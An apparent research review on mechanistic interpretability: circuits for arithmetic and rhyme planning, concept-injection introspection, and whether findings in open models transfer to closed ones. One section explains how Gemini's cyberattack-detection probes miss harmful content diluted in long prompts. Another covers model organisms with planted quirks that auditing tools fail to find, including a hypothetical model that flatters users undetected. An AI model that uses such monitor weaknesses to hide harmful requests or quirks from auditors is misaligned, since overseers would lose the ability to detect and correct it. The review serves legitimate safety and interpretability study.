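In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, and in the cross-layer version each feature can also contribute to later layers. They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's 30 million features for Haiku's MLP neurons. The replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns and includes correction terms wherever the two models differ. The nodes of the graph are the features active on the prompt, and each edge shows how much one feature directly affects another. The researchers prune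 the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they check it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

For example, the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

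The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where it worked. The graphs also miss any step that works by changing where an attention head attends, because the replacement model treats attention patterns as fixed.

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a library for drawing these graphs on open models, along with transcoders for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the circuit for multi-step questions in Google's Gemma-2-2B looks similar to the one in Claude. This check is only partly independent, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. Extending the method to more models takes a lot of computing time, because training a cross-layer transcoder for even one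 modest-sized model takes days on a high-end GPU.

### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contained two paths that ran in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 led to one for "near 36 plus near 60", and that led to one for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 led to one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and that led to one for "the sum ends in 5".

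One path gives a rough estimate of 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table because it stores one entry of the single-digit addition table. It is also active well outside arithmetic. For example, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the feature to add.

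Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add numbers from 0 to 99. Instead of training a dictionary of features, they fitted a formula to the activations for each number a:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fitted matrix. The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle that repeats every T numbers, so a line and a circle together make a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotation, the "clock" method that small networks use for modular addition. The table gives each number's position as a fraction of a full turn.

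| Period T | 36 | 59 | Total, without whole turns | Property of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Near 95 |

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in the fitted version of a number's activation instead of the real one. The real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits.

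The argument is weaker for Pythia and Llama, where it rests mainly on the finding that the last token also contains a helix for the sum. If a model represents numbers as helices, any method that gets the right answer could produce that helix.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, claims that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, with individual neurons promoting answers that fit simple patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the logits of "5", "005" and "905", and Nikankin and colleagues label it with both a digit pattern and a range of results. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they followed this paper in choosing their models, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain why the two papers disagree.

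### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

Much of the disagreement could come from describing the same mechanism in different ways. The circle with a period of 10 records the last digit, and the line and the circle with a period of 100 record the rough size, so the helix contains the same two kinds of information as Haiku's two paths. A neuron that responds to the point for 5 on the circle with a period of 10 would be active for 5, 15, 25 and so on. It could be described as a heuristic for answers ending in 5, or as Haiku's "sum ends in 5" feature.

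The accounts differ more in how Haiku combines the two inputs. Rotation applies one rule to every pair of digits, while a lookup table stores 6 + 9 separately from 7 + 9. If Haiku uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in 36 + 59 and 46 + 19 but not in 37 + 59. Damaging a rotation should affect the last digit of nearly every sum. But a table can also carry out a rotation. If each of the 100 pairs of digits had an entry that produced the right point on the circle, the result would be the same as rotating by one digit and then by the other, and both accounts would be correct at different levels of detail.

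The methods also favour different answers. Transcoder training rewards sparsity, which encourages the transcoder to split a circle into separate features, such as one per digit. A helix fit can only find a line and circles. So the difference between Haiku's table and GPT-J's rotation could come entirely from the methods. Outsiders could test this by drawing attribution graphs for addition in an open model and fitting a helix to the same activations, though only Anthropic can fit a helix to Haiku's activations.

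The evidence so far supports a weak form of universality. Haiku and the open models appear to represent a number's rough size and last digit, but no one has shown that they use the same circuit to combine the two.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A model could improvise such a line, choosing a rhyming word only when it reaches the end, or plan it, choosing the word first and writing towards it.

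The graph suggested that Haiku planned the last word of the second line, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also swapped in a "green" feature at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only at the newline. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

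Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions:

1. The feature promotes a word that comes later in the text.
2. Subtracting the feature early changes the next token, changes the words in between and removes the later word.

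No feature met both conditions, and the features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final word. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to improvise here, whereas Haiku plans. On some programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B did have features that met both conditions. In one task, a feature for the "1" in a later piece of code caused the model to write a comma several tokens earlier. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket instead.

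In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a larger test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a word's feature at the newline made the next line start with that word in 703 of 720 lines, but didn't change the rhyme. With "around" injected, a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with the original poem.

Jacopin had chosen features that directly promote a word, while Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished poem, so Jacopin's test could have missed features that represent a plan. Jacopin therefore ran a test without the transcoder, replacing Gemma-2-2B's entire residual stream at the newline with the one from a poem that was identical except for the preceding rhyme word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could be due to chance.

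### Larger open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards a different rhyme. Their steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another. Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

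Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, but steering the last word of the first line doesn't establish this. Steering may have the same effect as ending that line with a different word, and a model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one would then switch rhymes too. Their stronger evidence comes from a test in which they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line did lead towards it to some extent.

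Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 14B model could look one word ahead, choosing "an" because "accountant" would follow. In couplets, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the steered lines set up the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The attribution graphs suggest that the model wrote most of the line with little planning, then features marking that the line was about to end made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

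The results may conflict because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the steering could force the new rhyme onto either line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could help the model choose the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive to small amounts of preparation. Both groups found that planning increases with model size.

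Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. They took pairs of prompts ending in words with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced one prompt's activations at a single token, in every layer, with those from the other. Each cell in the table shows how many of 100 new lines took the other prompt's rhyme.

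| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. Around layer 30, its rhyme stopped depending on the last word and started depending on the newline. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of the transfer. Probes alone could have led a researcher to conclude that all three families plan as Claude does.

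Gemma-3-27B is the closest open match to Haiku so far, though the figures come from only five pairs of prompts. The swaps also show only that the newline holds information about the rhyme, while Haiku's features represented particular words.

### Size, training or method

Within a model family, size seems to affect whether the rhyme depends on the newline. Replacing the newline never changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-12B, but usually did in Gemma-3-27B. No single size threshold holds across families, though, because Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the newline and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B did. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so outsiders can't tell which open models are comparable in size.

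Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B are close in size, so the contrast between them suggests that training or architecture matters. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma differs. Its tokenizer treats the comma and the newline as two tokens, while those of Qwen and Llama combine them into one, but this can't be the whole explanation because Gemma-3-12B doesn't use the newline either. Training after the initial text-prediction stage may also contribute, since Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Jacopin tested only base models, which didn't rhyme at all until the prompt included several lines of a poem, so those models may differ from Haiku because of training as well as size. Lack of instruction tuning doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2-2B, however, because Nainani and colleagues tested the tuned version and it improvised too.

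A difference in method alone can produce a mismatch between models. In Jacopin's experiments, the effect of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and it varied more with the choice of transcoder than with the choice of model. A weak result from one transcoder is therefore poor evidence about a model. But method probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2-2B, where sparse-autoencoder features, transcoder features and direct swaps all failed to reveal a plan at the newline. Anthropic could run Ma and Rui's swaps on Haiku, which would give a figure directly comparable with those in their table.

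### Noticing an injected concept

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools, but the attribution graph showed a different method. Because a model's description of its own processing can be wrong, later work at Anthropic tested the narrower question of whether a model can detect a change to its activations.

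*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, used concept injection. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a running model, then ask whether it notices anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), they detected the injection about 20% of the time, most often when researchers injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network.

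*Latent Introspection* repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found signs of detection in it and in two other models. It measured the logits as well as the answers, since logits can reveal effects too weak to show up in the answers. For example, if an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.1% to 2% (invented numbers), the model would still almost always say no. The researchers also injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the model had to detect an injection that had already ended. In all three models the signal weakened in the final layers, which may be why it seldom affects the answer.

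*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes three other studies of injection or steering:

- Vogel (2025) replicated detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the model's preference for "yes" over "no" depended largely on how the prompt was framed.
- Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated concept injection in open models and examined a simpler explanation. An injected concept can make the preceding text look improbable to the model, which might then report an anomaly without having any access to its own state.
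- Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned models to detect steering. Accuracy reached 95.5% with no false alarms, and the models named 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training.

These results agree with Anthropic's basic finding that models can sometimes detect an injected concept. They don't show whether Claude is better at it than Qwen, because wording and a little extra training can greatly change the detection rate, and some experiments count answers while others measure logits. If Lederman and Mahowald's simpler explanation is right, it could apply to Claude too, and the agreement between models would then be weak evidence of introspection.

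A brief search found no replication on open models of the global workspace paper that Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. The paper is only about three months old, and other groups may be running tests now or may have published results that this search missed.

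## Open models beside closed ones from the same developer

An open model from the same company should be the best stand-in for a closed model. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not of Gemini, and OpenAI publishes those of gpt-oss but not of its main GPT models. Each pair probably shares engineers, code and some training data, unlike GPT and Qwen. Chlenski and colleagues couldn't test this because they compared GPT and Gemini only with Llama and Qwen.

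### What each pair shares

Google says it built Gemma 3 from the same research and technology as Gemini 2.0, and the two use the same tokenizer. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Google hasn't named the larger model. If it was a version of Gemini, Gemma 3's predictions should resemble Gemini's more than an unrelated model's do, though a model can match another's outputs without copying its circuits.

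OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. It said that it had drawn on techniques from its most advanced internal models, including o3, and that the post-training resembled that of o4-mini. Both o3 and o4-mini were closed models that reason at length before answering. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. OpenAI has since released several newer closed models, so the ones related to gpt-oss are now an older generation.

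"The same research and technology" could mean a shared attention design and shared data, or much less. Neither company has published the size or training data of its closed models. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note that developers routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret. They also note that developers of open-weight models often don't disclose the mix of training data, so outsiders can't work out the differences from the open models either.

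### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind has made Gemma unusually easy to study by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on it and releasing them publicly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3. Both include SAEs trained on a layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
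|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | 270 million, and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion |
| Layers | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | All |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All models |
| Number of SAEs | More than 400, or over 2,000 counting different levels of sparsity | About 4,500 in the layer-by-layer set |
| Activations stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

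The figure of 4,500 follows from the configurations that McDougall and colleagues list. The five models have 188 layers in total, and each layer has SAEs at three positions, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, for both the base and chat versions. Extra SAEs at selected layers have up to a million features.

Gemma Scope 2 also addresses the shared seed that Paulo and Belrose noted in the first collection. It includes SAEs trained from different seeds at four layers of each model, for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Someone comparing two Gemma models can now check whether their dictionaries differ more than dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds.

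Cross-layer transcoders, the type Anthropic used to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, are available only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models because they take much more compute to train.

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents the tools as a way to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems in Gemma, and makes no claim about Gemini. In a second post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has given fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority. The team's most detailed published work on Gemini's activations uses probes, a simpler tool.

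### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations about halfway through the network. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of asking a language model to judge each request. The results informed the probes Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

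The main difficulty was handling prompts of up to a million tokens. A probe gives each token a score and has to combine the scores into one. In an invented example, harmful tokens score 9, all others score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. If a ten-token prompt has two harmful tokens, the average is (18 − 8)/10 = 1, so the probe raises the alarm. If a thousand-token prompt has the same two harmful tokens, the average is (18 − 998)/1,000 = −0.98, so the probe misses the attack.

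Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but then a single odd token in a long, harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged the scores within every run of ten tokens and took the highest average. In the example, two neighbouring harmful tokens still give 1, while a lone harmless token that scores 3 gives (3 − 9)/10 = −0.6.

The actual probes weight tokens by learned attention and use several heads, but they showed the same trade-off:

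| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Highest token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

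Kramár and colleagues also tried their designs on Gemma-2-9B, using 12 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news. The attention-weighted average did as well as any other design on Gemma, but much worse than the best ones on Gemini. The Gemma tests had no million-token prompts, so this result doesn't show that the two models differ internally. A fair comparison would train the same designs on both models with the same data.

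A probing method has carried over from the open Gemma to the closed Gemini. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) introduced the attention-weighted probe in work with Gemma-2-9B, and Kramár and colleagues adapted it for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained every Gemini probe on Gemini's own activations, so the probes don't depend on the two models sharing any features.

No one appears to have published a case where a feature, circuit or steering vector found in Gemma was then confirmed in Gemini, or one found in gpt-oss was confirmed in a closed GPT model. Google and OpenAI could run such tests and may have done so privately.

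### Size, experts and post-training

Size alone can change a mechanism within one model family. In Ma and Rui's rhyming tests, Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline and Gemma-3-12B didn't, although they share a developer, a generation and a published design. Gemini differs from Gemma-3-27B in more than size, so finding no planning in Gemma doesn't show that Gemini doesn't plan.

The architecture may also differ. Google describes Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, like OLMoE, while Gemma 3 sends every token through all of its MLP weights. Both gpt-oss models use experts, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its closed models do. There is little evidence that using experts changes the circuits a model learns, since Xu's comparison of circuits included only one mixture-of-experts model.

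Post-training seems to change a model's features only modestly, at least in models of Gemma's size. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking the SAEs for the base versions and adjusting them on Gemma's own replies to users. They cite earlier DeepMind work in which most features survived this step without replacement.

But a few changed features can matter a great deal. The copyright-refusal feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS-20B controls a behaviour that post-training probably created. A closed GPT model could have a matching feature, since OpenAI trains both models to refuse requests for copyrighted material, or it could refuse through a different mechanism. OpenAI could check by looking for the feature in the closed model.

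There is less evidence about the effects of long reinforcement learning than about the other differences. This training rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, but no study covered so far isolates its effect on circuits.

### The same behaviour after different training

Even when two models behave alike, the way each one learned the behaviour can affect what interpretability tools find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk. If a tool can't find a planted quirk, researchers have little reason to trust it on a model with unknown quirks.

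Szablewski and colleagues used two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three harmless quirks. One set of models treated false claims about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and a third brought up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods. Most were variations on the usual approach of further training a finished model on examples of the quirk or documents describing it. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for the original OLMo training stage in which the model learns to prefer one answer to another. They reported 54 models in the abstract they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, and 61 in the fuller version of July 2026.

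The researchers tuned the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find. Nearly all versions came within six percentage points of the realistic version's rate. The researchers also checked that each quirk seldom appeared outside its intended context.

One of the tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers collected activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk and measured how often a second model could identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

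| How the model got its quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly on quirk data | 41.1% |
| Only those trained by the realistic method | 10.8% |
| Models trained on the outputs of a directly trained model | 16.3% |

The last row covers part of a further set of 96 models. The rest of the set includes models trained on the outputs of a model that had only been told in its prompt to show the quirk. In each case, the two models had different architectures, with a Gemma model learning from an OLMo model or the reverse.

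The best training method for one quirk was often not the best for another, and the ranking of methods could also change with the architecture. The methods ranked similarly on OLMo and Gemma for the Italian food quirk but differently for the cake baking quirk. Models with the submarine quirk were harder to interpret when trained on synthetic text than when trained on text from existing datasets, although both groups showed the quirk equally often.

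Szablewski and colleagues retrained only the cake-baking models on the same data in a different order. This made little difference, which suggests that chance doesn't explain these results. But the tools mostly failed to find the cake-baking quirk in the first place, and scores already close to zero can't vary much.

This is a serious problem for inferring what a closed model does from its open sibling. Suppose Gemma and Gemini both flatter users, and an activation oracle detects the flattery in Gemma. If Google trained the two differently, the same tool could miss it in Gemini, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that Gemini doesn't flatter users. The study shows that the quirk is easier to read from some models than from others, but not that the models produce it through different circuits. The models are also tiny by current standards, and none learned its quirk through reinforcement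 learning or pretraining.

The strongest results came from comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version that hadn't yet learned the quirk. Researchers can make a rough comparison of this kind with Gemma 3, because Google publishes both base and chat versions. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in its post-trained form, and outsiders have no access to activations from any version of Gemini or OpenAI's closed GPT models.

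### Larger open models

Researchers can now study models that are both open and capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as the largest Gemma 3.

Most circuit research still uses models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The largest open model in the rhyming experiments, Llama-3.1-70B, is one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3. If researchers studied circuits in Kimi K3, size would be a weaker objection to applying the results to Gemini, but the two models would still differ in developer and training.

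The main obstacle is the computing power and storage required. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute to make the first Gemma Scope. For a single position in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, they stored activations for 8 billion tokens. Each activation has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so the activations for that position take up about 115 terabytes. Total storage grows with the width of the residual stream and the number of layers.

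Running large models is becoming easier. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe. Both host widely used open models and let researchers read their internal states for free. Patching a few attention heads in a hosted model takes far less compute than training SAEs for every layer.

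### Whether an open model can support claims about a closed one

"How Open Must Language Models be" argues that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for research that evaluates, compares or explains models. For work on internal mechanisms, it considers closed models unsuitable and open-weight models only "sometimes" suitable, because some questions also require the training data or code.

Part of the argument is that a product like Gemini or ChatGPT is more than a language model. It may add a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a second model, so outsiders can't tell which part caused an answer. The product can also change. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% in how well they identified prime numbers, and neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available to check.

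These are good reasons to do the experiments on open models. They don't make the results true of closed ones, and König and colleagues explain why that step is hard. They study experiments on training, such as whether adding mathematical text improves reasoning, and define the effect of a change a under a training recipe ψ as

effect = (average outcome with a, given ψ) − (average outcome without a, given ψ)

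If the extra text raises a small model's score from 40 to 46 (invented numbers), the effect is 6 points for that model's recipe. It could be 1 point for a much larger model, or none. König and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity, which apply to interpretability in much the same way:

| Validity | What it would mean for an ablation in Gemma meant to explain Gemini |
|---|---|
| Statistical | The effect is larger than random variation between prompts |
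| Internal | The ablation caused the effect |
| External | Ablating the corresponding part of Gemini has the same effect |
| Construct | The test measures the behaviour that the researcher cares about |

Small-scale experiments do well on the first two, because researchers control everything and can repeat the experiment, but their external validity is weaker. According to König and colleagues, no number of experiments on small models can show that a result holds at a larger scale; someone has to test it there. Experiments on small models also can't show anything about a behaviour that appears only in larger ones.

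One developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions mostly concern the loss, which changes smoothly with model size, and they often fail when the training recipe changes. Several groups found that their prediction formulas held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

Gemma is also a weaker proxy than the kind König and colleagues define, which is trained with a scaled-down version of the original recipe. Gemma 3 differs from Gemini 2.5 in architecture, and probably in training method and data. The developer could provide a proper proxy by publishing a small model trained the same way as the closed one, but that would reveal much of the recipe.

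Open models are still worth studying. Millions of people use them, and the best are close enough to the frontier that their own failures matter. Researchers can also use them to find out which tools work, as the attention-weighted probe shows. A precise finding in Gemma gives Google something specific to look for in Gemini, which takes much less work than searching from scratch. But researchers shouldn't report the finding as a fact about Gemini until someone has checked it there.

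### Access for outside evaluators

The direct solution is to let outsiders test the closed model itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. It isn't clear that either commitment covers access to weights or activations. An embedded evaluator might have access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff but still be able to study a model only through its outputs.

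Evaluators wouldn't need the closed model's weights to check whether a finding from its open sibling holds there. An evaluator could give OpenAI the texts that activate the copyright-refusal feature in gpt-oss. OpenAI could then fit a map from gpt-oss to the closed model, steer with the translated feature, and report what happens. The hosted services for open models already let researchers run such experiments remotely, and Google reads Gemini's activations whenever its probes run. The harder problems are probably commercial secrecy and trust, since an evaluator who can't see the activations has to rely on the company to run the test correctly.
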